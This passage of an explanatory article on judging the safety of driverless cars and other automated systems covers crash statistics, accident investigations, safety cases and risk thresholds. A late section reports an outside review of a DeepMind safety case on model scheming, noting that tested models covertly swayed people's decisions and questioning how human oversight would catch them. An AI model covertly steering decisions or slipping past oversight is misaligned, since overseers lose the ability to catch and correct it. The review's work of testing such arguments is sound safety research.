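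Tesla's driverless record is shorter still. Its taxi service began in Austin in 2025 with a human supervisor in each car. By July 2026, its cars had covered only 380,000 miles without supervision, according to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek. At the human crash rate Waymo uses as its benchmark for all five cities, an average driver would have about a 24% chance of driving that far without an injury crash, so even a record with no injury crashes would prove little so far.

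The American crash reports don't cover services in China, such as Baidu's Apollo Go, so neither Jang nor the institute could include them. Comparing those services with Waymo would require their mileage, crash reports with a similar threshold for reporting minor damage, and a crash rate for human drivers on Chinese streets.

Even without mileage data, researchers can compare the kinds of crash that different cars have, though not how often they crash. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path each made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The federal data are easy to misread, however. Waymo reports that its driverless cars have no operator, while Cruise listed a remote one, so a researcher who selected only cars with no operator would get 455 Waymo crashes and one other crash. Fleet operators also tow cars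 that can't resume driving on their own, even if the damage is slight, so counting tow-aways can make their crashes look more serious than they are.

### Why supervised miles are different

Companies often have far more supervised driving to report than unsupervised driving, but dangerous software can have a good crash record when test drivers supervise it. Suppose a system would cause ten crashes per million miles without supervision, and an attentive test driver prevents 95% of them. The supervised cars then crash once every two million miles, 88% less often than the human drivers in the institute's study. If the company removes the test drivers, its cars will crash about two and a half times as often as those human drivers.

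In the 2024 study of San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than the supervised test cars of all companies combined, while Cruise's crashed more often.

### Freeways, snow, new cities and new software

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because its cars have driven relatively few miles on freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides separate human crash rates for freeways, so a comparison will be possible once Waymo has driven enough freeway miles.

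The freeway results may be quite different. Waymo's greatest advantage on city streets is at intersections, which freeways largely lack. Most fatal freeway crashes are single-vehicle, rear-end or secondary crashes. Waymo's cars have had hardly any single-vehicle crashes, but they improve least on human drivers in rear-end crashes. Faster traffic also leaves less time to react and makes it more dangerous to stop in a lane when something goes wrong. None of the 64 crashes in the institute's study happened on a road with a speed limit above 45 miles per hour.

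Snow is an even larger gap in the evidence. None of the five cities gets much of it, so more miles in Phoenix, for example, won't show whether the sensors can locate a lane covered in slush.

Waymo's crash record varies even between cities without snow. Its injury crash rate is 65% below the human benchmark in Los Angeles and 90% below it in San Francisco. Early figures for a city can also be weak evidence of safety. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two on average over the same distance, and they would have had none about 15% of the time.

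Software changes are harder to assess because Waymo combines all its versions in one record. An earlier Waymo data release covered 170.7 million miles through December 2025, so the cars drove roughly a third of the current total in the following six months. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% in both data releases. This is good evidence that the cars didn't become much worse as the fleet grew, but a bad version used briefly could have little effect on an average over many versions.

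Waymo's cars have recently driven nearly 4 million miles a week, and at that pace the company can expect two or three injury crashes weekly. A software update that doubled the rate would probably stand out within a month or two. Serious-injury crashes have averaged one per 90 million miles, or about one every six months, so that rate could double unnoticed for years. A larger fleet would reveal the problem sooner, but it would also expose more people each week because more cars would be running the same faulty software.

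A larger fleet could also put more traffic on the road. Waymo uses the wrong calculation when it argues that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. Because its cars have injury crashes at 18% of the human rate, they could drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. However, a taxi ride that replaces a train journey or a walk takes no human driver off the road, so it adds some crash risk however well the software drives.

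## What accident investigations have found

Waymo's crash record can show that its cars injure people less often than human drivers do, but finding out why a particular crash happened takes an investigation. Investigators reconstruct the accident from data recorders, documents and interviews. At each step they ask what should have prevented the harm and why it didn't, and they often trace the failure back to the organisation that designed or ran the system.

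Accident investigations can't provide a failure rate, because investigators select cases that went badly. A company with the same weaknesses but better luck may never be investigated. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the warning signs look more obvious than they were.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the software. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data to reconstruct the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

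| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label switches between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle", and the software predicts that she will stay still |
| 1.5 | The label returns to "other", and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and starts a one-second delay before any braking |
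| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the car begins to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits her at 39 miles per hour |

Every time the software changed its label for the woman, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. It also couldn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing that way.

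Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely. Judging by its recorded speed, the car was about 22 metres away when the delay began. Braking from that moment at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to roughly 18 miles per hour (ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force), and the woman might have survived.

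Uber had removed other safeguards. It switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar might interfere with Uber's. In a later track test, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. A camera filmed the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. If they had watched more often, they would have had a good chance of catching a problem. On the fatal trip, the operator streamed a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the time looking down.

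The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. This finding is fair, because an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. But such a lapse was predictable from experiments on people supervising automation. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's drug-impaired decision to cross and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

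Uber resumed testing nine months later with two operators, a camera system that detected when the driver looked away, and the Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It had solved the interference problem by changing the frequency of its own radars, which suggests it could have kept the emergency braking on all along.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. Cruise says its car could not have avoided hitting her. The software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath it.

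Pulling out of traffic is sensible after a minor bump, but a car should stay still if a person is under it. The software needed the person's location to choose correctly. A crash database would probably list this as one injury crash that a human driver started, and leave out the part that Cruise could have prevented.

Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators and the media. The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents (Rogerson, 2024, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). Cruise had planned to show regulators the full video, but connection problems interrupted it in some meetings. Staff never mentioned the dragging aloud, preferring to let the "video speak for itself" (Fortune, 2024). They gave the media an incomplete video because the company was fixated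 on shifting blame to the human driver.

California suspended Cruise's driverless licence on 24 October. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission later opened investigations, according to Smart Cities Dive. Quinn Emanuel was investigating its own clients, which is a reason for caution, but it still found a failure of leadership and an "us-versus-them" attitude toward regulators. That attitude is itself a safety problem, because regulators often depend on the company for the data they need to decide whether the rest of the fleet should keep driving.

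### Patriot missiles in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units attacked 11 targets. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two were friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three people died.

The Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. A Royal Air Force inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found a series of contributing factors:

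- The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure, and the cockpit gave its crew no warning.
- The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method.
- The software's criteria for recognising a missile covered weapons from around the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a limited picture of the surrounding airspace.
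- The army had trained the crew to fire early and trust the system.

If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The inquiry estimated that they had about a minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. A minute might have been long enough to ask a neighbouring battery about the aircraft, but in ten seconds the crew could do little except accept the software's classification. US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004), which means the procedures themselves were part of the problem.

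Hawley, a US Army researcher, traced the shootings to decisions that developers and commanders had made years earlier. Tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. The army assumed that operators would compensate, but nobody tested this assumption. Twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened the operators' ability to keep track of aircraft, according to an army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

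The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, pointed out that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, there were nine missiles to engage and about 41,000 friendly flights. Suppose the software recognised every real missile and mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would flag nine missiles and about four friendly aircraft, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. An operator who had learned to trust the system in drills full of enemy missiles would have no reason to expect so many false warnings.

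### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

MCAS, the function that pushed the 737 MAX's nose down, did not use AI. Boeing added it because the plane's larger engines tended to raise the nose further when it was already high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta read about 20 degrees too high. This triggered MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, which lowered the nose more than 20 times over six minutes as the pilots kept raising it. The pilots didn't fully counter the last few commands, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The following March, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

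Boeing's safety analysis rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Federal guidance supported a response time of three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, but the Lion Air pilots took longer.

Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but it simulated only the movement of the plane's tail, not the sensor fault that would cause it. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that the real fault also made the captain's control column shake and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. An NTSB director said this scenario was never evaluated in the simulator, HeraldNet reported.

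The assumption about pilots also affected the plane's design. Under aviation rules, a hazard's rating determines how reliable the equipment must be, so confidence in the pilots allowed Boeing to meet a lower standard for MCAS. Indonesian investigators found that relying on a single sensor made MCAS vulnerable. They also found that the lack of information about MCAS in manuals and training made it harder for crews to respond, according to The Jakarta Post (2019).

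The Indonesian report listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*), so MCAS was only part of the explanation. Boeing's assumptions were consistent with official guidance, and the NTSB was concerned that manufacturers were still using the same process for other aircraft, which a count of 737 MAX crashes could not have shown.

### Waymo, 2025 and 2026

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its stop sign out. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. At least five of these incidents happened after Waymo updated its software to address the problem. Waymo issued a formal software recall in December. A month later, a remote worker's wrong information led a Waymo past a stopped bus, so improving the driving software alone would not have prevented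 every violation.

Nobody was hurt in these incidents, and none of them would appear in a crash record. They still matter because a child getting off a bus may walk straight into the road.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software is designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. Waymo said that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but that a surge in requests delayed staff's answers. Some cars sat in the road and added to the traffic jams.

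The Waymo that strayed onto a freeway in October 2025 also stopped in traffic before the crash that sent a pickup truck onto the road below. When a self-driving car can't determine how to proceed, stopping is usually safe on a quiet street but can be one of the most dangerous responses on a freeway.

Public information about these three problems comes largely from Waymo, the school district and journalists, and is much less detailed than the findings about Uber. The explanation for the blackout delays comes from Waymo itself.

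### What the cases have in common

Uber, the US Army and Boeing all relied on people to correct the machine's errors without testing whether they could. The harm went beyond losing one safeguard, because each organisation also used its trust in people to justify a weaker machine. Uber delayed emergency braking partly to give the operator time to act, and the army fielded software that it knew could misclassify aircraft. Better tests would have taken comparatively little effort, since Boeing could have switched on the other alarms in its simulator and Uber could have watched its own videos.

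A fallback can also cause accidents, so its failure rate has to be assessed separately. Suppose a driverless car stops or pulls over unexpectedly once every 10,000 miles, and one in 1,000 of those manoeuvres injures someone, which is one injury per 10 million miles. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week, about as much as Waymo's, would injure someone this way every two and a half weeks on average. A test that checked only whether the car stopped would count these manoeuvres as successes.

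If one Waymo misjudges a school bus, every other Waymo running the same software is likely to make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas another human driver might not. A fault that appears only in unusual conditions can therefore affect hundreds of cars at once. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, Cruise had to recall the software in its whole fleet of 950.

The blackout shows why this can also overwhelm a human backup. Waymo's 70 or so remote staff may be enough when cars run into trouble at different times. But if 700 cars requested help at once and each request took 30 seconds, the staff would need ten rounds, or five minutes, to handle them all. Companies usually quote average waiting times from ordinary days, which are a poor guide to such an event. A company would have to test its staff with a simulated citywide failure.

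A single good fix to shared software can reach every car, but it often addresses only the cause that engineers have found, and other causes may remain. After the Lion Air crash, American regulators told airlines to make sure pilots knew how to switch off the system that moved the tail. The Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently did switch it off, but the nose was already so far down that they had to keep pulling hard on the controls. Flight data suggest that the system was back on shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down one last time.

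In 2006, the army tested new Patriot software that was supposed to correct many of the problems from Iraq. Hawley reports that simulated attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent. Many of the same human errors recurred, partly because the crews' training had not improved enough.

The rarer a fault is, the more encounters without a mistake a company needs to show that a fix works. If Waymo's cars had been illegally passing one stopped bus in 100, they would need about 300 encounters without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below 1%, so a handful of successful tests with a parked bus would prove very little.

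### Independent investigation and near-miss reporting

In aviation, accident investigators are usually separate from the manufacturer, the airline and the regulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does not write rules or certify aircraft and can only recommend changes, as it told Congress in 2019. It doesn't assign blame, and American law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This gives people less reason to hide their mistakes from investigators.

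An international agreement, Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, sets out how countries share the work of investigating air accidents. Indonesia led the Lion Air investigation, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part because Boeing designed and built the plane in the United States. The NTSB's independence mattered because the faulty assumptions about pilots were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If the FAA had investigated the crashes alone, it would have had to find fault with its own guidance.

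Aviation also collects reports of near misses. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots, controllers and mechanics can report errors and dangerous situations. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. NASA removes names and warns the industry about hazards. Since people choose what to report, the number of reports can't show how often failures happen, but even one report can reveal a hazard nobody had thought of.

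People can report a near miss without anyone recognising it as one. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the same plane had the same sensor fault, and a different crew stopped MCAS with the cutout switches. The captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude warnings and a third warning light. The NTSB's list of the problems he reported doesn't include the repeated nose-down commands, and the plane took off again with the fault. Even a clear warning may not lead to action. The Defense Science Board noted that the military's identification system had performed poorly in many exercises before 2003, and said it was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

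Driverless cars have only part of this system. The NTSB chooses a small number of road accidents to investigate, and the most detailed public account of the Cruise accident came from lawyers the company hired. After the Uber crash, the NTSB recommended that federal regulators require developers to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and that regulators evaluate those assessments. Submitting one was voluntary at the time. American companies' duty to report crashes generally doesn't cover near misses.

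This is a missed opportunity because driverless cars are unusually good at recording near misses. A pilot has to notice a mistake and decide to report it, whereas a car can log every hard brake and every sudden change in how it classifies an object. But companies usually own the data and, because they compete with each other, have little reason to share them. In Austin, outsiders could document the illegal passes because the school buses had their own cameras.

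Hospitals are further behind in investigating accidents. England has an independent body, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates patient safety problems without assigning blame and protects what staff tell it. The United States has no equivalent of the NTSB for hospitals, although a 2005 law lets them share confidential reports of errors and near misses with patient safety organisations.

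Both arrangements depend on somebody noticing that something went wrong, which is harder with diagnostic AI than with a car. A doctor who finds retinopathy a year after screening software cleared the patient may reasonably assume that it developed in the meantime. To check, an investigator would need the original photographs, the software's output and a record of which version produced it. A clinic that doesn't keep all three may never be able to tell whether the software missed the disease.

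## Safety cases and the question of how safe is safe enough

Test mileage, simulations, proofs, clinical trials and accident reports each leave gaps, and somebody still has to decide whether to put the system into service. In many industries, engineers support that decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins) traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) traces the term to a 1989 regulation for British chemical sites.

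A safety case can fail because the evidence doesn't support its main claim, or because the claim sets too low a standard. A company could prove that its driverless taxis are as safe as the average driver and still not satisfy someone who thinks the average driver is too dangerous.

### Building a small safety case and attacking it

A safety case starts with a top claim about the whole system. Its authors split that claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support directly with evidence, such as test results. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the sub-claims and the sub-claims to the top claim. A defeater is a reason the argument could be wrong.

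Suppose a company makes this top claim: "On dry roads in this city, our driverless taxis injure people at intersections with traffic lights no more often than human drivers do." It might offer the following support:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The software detects other road users in time | It detected all 3,000 pedestrians in a set of test recordings |
| It responds safely to what it detects | It did at least as well as a model of an attentive driver in 5,000 simulated scenarios |
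| If it can't continue, it stops somewhere safe | It did so in 200 trials on a test track |
| The taxis in service run the software that engineers tested | The company keeps records of every version |

The argument is that the taxi can cause an injury only by failing to detect someone, responding badly or stopping in a dangerous place. If all three are rare enough, and the test results hold for the taxis on the road, the top claim follows.

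A critic could first object that, by the zero-failure bound, detecting all 3,000 pedestrians shows only that the software probably misses fewer than one in 1,000. If the fleet passes 50,000 pedestrians a day at intersections, it could miss up to 50 a day. Most of those misses would be harmless, but the company hasn't shown how many. If the recordings contain ten similar views of each pedestrian, the bound rises to one in 100.

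The argument can also fail when the evidence for each sub-claim is good. Uber's test car in Tempe detected the pedestrian in good time but lost track of her path. A similar taxi could pass the detection test, and it could also pass the simulations if they gave its planning software correct, stable labels. Neither test would reveal the fault, which lies between detection and planning.

Other defeaters come from what the company left out. No sub-claim covers a remote worker who gives wrong advice, and the top claim rests on the unstated assumption that the traffic lights are working.

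The company can answer a defeater by gathering more evidence, changing the design or narrowing the top claim. For example, it could test the detection and planning software together. Narrowing the claim to exclude intersections with dark traffic lights wouldn't be enough, because a power cut can begin while a taxi is at an intersection. If a doubt remains, the company can accept it as a residual risk, but it should record the risk and its reasons for accepting it.

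Small doubts also add up. If the company is 95% confident in each of the four sub-claims, there could be as much as a 20% chance that at least one is false, not counting the chance that the argument omits a fifth sub-claim it needs.

### What UL 4600 requires

In April 2020, the American standards organisation UL published the first edition of UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles. The project grew out of talks that followed a UL event held a month after the Uber crash, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

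The current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes that the vehicle operates "without human supervision". A company therefore can't fill a gap in its safety argument by saying that an attentive human would take over, as Uber and Boeing in effect did. The standard also covers services and support processes that materially affect safety, which presumably include a taxi company's remote assistance.

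UL 4600 lists topics that the safety case must address, including risk analysis, testing, data integrity, maintenance and the validation of machine learning, but it doesn't tell engineers how to build the vehicle. Each requirement has prompts, some compulsory and others recommended, about things engineers might overlook. The first edition ran to 281 pages and had prompts about lightning striking a moving car and detecting black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road.

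The standard also sets no minimum number of test miles. Instead, the company must argue that its mix of analysis, simulation, track tests and road tests is adequate, both for the original vehicle and for each software update (UL, 2023). Applying this requirement to each update is sensible because the software keeps changing.

To conform to the 2020 edition, a company had to audit itself and have an independent assessor check the result. The assessor could be one of its own employees, although Philip Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, recommended an outside firm. A company that conformed received no special certificate and didn't have to announce it. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". This privacy may help engineers speak frankly, but it leaves passengers and pedestrians with little information.

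According to UL, the standard also doesn't define pass/fail criteria or acceptable levels of risk. Its text describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". Two companies could both conform even if one claimed to be 10% safer than human drivers and the other claimed to be 90% safer.

ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic parts. According to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the standard doesn't address how well a system performs when nothing has broken, which is the subject of ISO 21448. ISO/TS 5083, published in April 2025, adds guidance on designing, testing and monitoring automated driving systems, including how to choose a criterion for acceptable risk.

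### Bias and paperwork

Nancy Leveson, one of the computer scientists who ran the 27-version experiment on redundant software, is the best-known critic of safety cases. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises two of her objections. People who start by concluding that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and ignore the rest (confirmation bias). They may also write the argument after the design is finished, when design changes are expensive. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

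The most notorious example, which did not involve AI, is the Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

BAE Systems, which manufactured the Nimrod aircraft, and a Ministry of Defence team produced its safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's findings as reported in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. It became a box-ticking exercise because those involved widely assumed that the aircraft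 was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. A driverless-car company with tens of millions of incident-free miles could easily make the same assumption.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. He also recommended calling safety cases "risk cases", a name that might prompt authors to look for dangers. The British government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected that one, according to the UK MAA's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014).

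The scepticism of Habli and colleagues is notable because they work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the theory behind modern safety cases. They dismiss some objections, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they take confirmation bias seriously. They also found little rigorous evidence that safety cases make systems safer or are as good a use of money as the alternatives. Most safety work lacks such evidence, because its effects are hard to measure.

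One alternative is for regulators to write detailed rules that every product must follow. Such rules work well for mature technology, but they're hard to write for driverless cars, whose makers use different sensors and software.

### Reviewers, defeaters and indicators

Defenders of safety cases have three main replies to the charge of bias. One is to make authors record defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) and explain how they resolved each one. Reviewers can check this record, but authors may list only the doubts they know how to answer.

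Independent review helps, particularly if the reviewer sets out to show that the system is unsafe, as Leveson recommends. But the Nimrod had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, and *The Nimrod Review* found that the company shared responsibility for the failure. A reviewer also needs enough time, access to the evidence and freedom to give an unwelcome answer.

The remaining option is to keep testing the safety case after deployment. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a claim in the safety case may be false. Wagner and Carlan distinguish lagging indicators, such as crashes and traffic violations, from leading ones, such as sensor faults and perception errors. If an indicator crosses its limit, the company should investigate and may have to ground the fleet.

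Leading indicators give an earlier warning because the events they track are more common. Suppose a fleet normally has 20 cases a week in which the software detects a pedestrian late, and one serious injury a year. If an update doubles both rates, late detections will probably rise to about 40 in the first week, far outside normal variation, while the extra injury might not happen for months.

However, software can't log a pedestrian it never detected. To count missed pedestrians, the company would need people or separate software to review a sample of the recordings. Someone also has to check that fewer late detections mean fewer injuries, which is why Wagner and Carlan recommend comparing predictions with actual results. Both worked for Edge Case Research, which helped UL develop the standard and advises companies on safety, so they have a stake in the approach. They acknowledge that at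 launch a company has too little data to be confident that its indicators are within their limits.

### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

AI developers have begun writing safety cases for general-purpose models too. Google DeepMind published one arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The company argued that to cause such harm, the model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use that knowledge. If tests showed that the model lacked either one, it couldn't cause severe harm this way.

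Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months looking for flaws in this argument (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). They praised DeepMind for publishing it and for setting out its structure clearly, but found serious gaps.

One weakness was the safety case's reliance on human oversight. DeepMind assumed that staff would supervise the model at least as closely as they supervise human employees, and that it would therefore need exceptional stealth to get away with sabotage. But the company didn't specify who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene, what authority they would have or how they would shut the model down. The reviewers also pointed out that a model can produce more work than people can check. In some of DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being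 caught.

The reviewers cited real cases in which ordinary oversight failed. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million after 45 minutes of trading. Neither case involved stealth, which weakens the claim that severe harm requires it. Knight Capital is the weaker example because its losses fell below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which was losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths. The CrowdStrike failure meets that threshold, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone.

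The other main objection was that DeepMind relied on testing the product. Test results for one version don't automatically apply to the next. The model might also help write the software used to test it. Good scores can't show that a company will keep its safeguards under commercial pressure. Industries such as aviation examine the organisation and its working methods as well as the product, and the Uber crash showed why that matters.

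Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests.

None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to approve the model or had written it only as research, yet they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. Bloomfield also helped create the review method, so the team wasn't a neutral judge of how well the method worked. But the objection about oversight still holds, because a company that relies on people to catch errors has to describe how they will do it and test whether they can.

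### Four possible thresholds

Even a well-argued safety case is inadequate if its top claim is too weak. The most common proposal is that a machine should be better than the average human. According to UL Standards & Engagement, a bill in the US Congress would apply a version of this standard to driverless lorries, requiring a safety case that shows an "equivalent or greater" level of safety compared with other vehicles.

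The average human crash rate is easy to measure, but it includes drunk and distracted drivers. Suppose such drivers cover 10% of all miles and crash ten times as often as careful ones. The average crash rate is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times the careful rate. A car that is 30% safer than average would crash 1.33 times as often as a careful driver, so a careful driver who switched to it would be at greater risk.

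Human performance may be a poor baseline for another reason. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often compare AI with people or older systems that nobody formally certified. In some studies, ophthalmologists examining the eye directly caught only about a third of diabetic retinopathy cases, so software could do better than they did and still miss most patients with the disease.

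A stricter threshold requires the machine to be as good as a competent and careful human, the standard Britain adopted for self-driving vehicles in 2024. This threshold can also be used to judge individual actions. A competent driver doesn't pass a stopped school bus with its stop sign out, so a driverless taxi that does fails the standard, however few crashes its fleet has had. But it is hard to measure how often careful people crash. Waymo's comparison with a model of an attentive driver avoids this problem, but only for the emergencies it simulates.

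British safety law has long used a different test, which is that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a better night sensor costs $1,000 per car, or $3 million for a fleet of 3,000, and would prevent one death. If officials value preventing a death at $10 million, the company has to fit the sensor, even if its cars are already much safer than human drivers. If the sensor cost $100,000 per car, the total would be $300 million, and the company could reasonably refuse.

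This test keeps pressure on companies to improve, but they usually make the estimates themselves and have an interest in making improvements look expensive. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore also suggests an upper limit on risk, about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for a member of the public. Road crashes killed about 1 in 8,600 Americans in 2024, so ordinary driving in the United States would exceed that limit.

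### Fewer deaths overall, but more among pedestrians

A single total can hide a change in who gets hurt. Suppose human drivers in a region kill 100 people a year, and driverless cars replace all of them:

| Group | Deaths a year with human drivers | Deaths a year with driverless cars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 70 | 28 | 60% lower |
| Pedestrians | 30 | 42 | 40% higher |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 30% lower |

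The cars save 30 lives a year overall and are much safer than the average human driver. But 12 more pedestrians die each year, and those pedestrians may never have chosen to ride in one. The cars would fail a threshold of no added risk for any group.

That rule is attractive because it stops a company from protecting its customers by putting other people at greater risk. Koopman and the law professor William Widen similarly argue that a lower death toll doesn't excuse shifting risk onto vulnerable people. But in this example, keeping human drivers would mean 30 more deaths a year. The best response would be to find out why the cars hit pedestrians and fix the cause, or to lower the cars' speed where people are walking. The hard choice between following the rule and preventing those deaths arises only if neither works.

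Applying the rule also takes much more evidence. Pedestrians account for roughly one in six American road deaths, so showing that a fleet kills no more of them than human drivers do would take about 1.65 billion miles without a pedestrian death, six times the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for all deaths. At Waymo's recent pace, that would take about eight years. Separate tests for children, wheelchair users and people walking at night would take even longer. A regulator would therefore have to choose a few groups and rely partly on injury data and targeted scenario tests.

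Under UL 4600, the developer makes these choices. Wagner and Carlan write that what counts as an unreasonable risk depends on the organisation's "risk appetite", though they also want its criteria to match regulatory requirements and society's expectations. Risk appetite is an odd standard when much of the risk falls on people outside the organisation.

### Whether to deploy early

In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars would lead to more deaths. They modelled a policy that allowed the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and compared it with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The early policy saved more lives in nearly all the futures they considered, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

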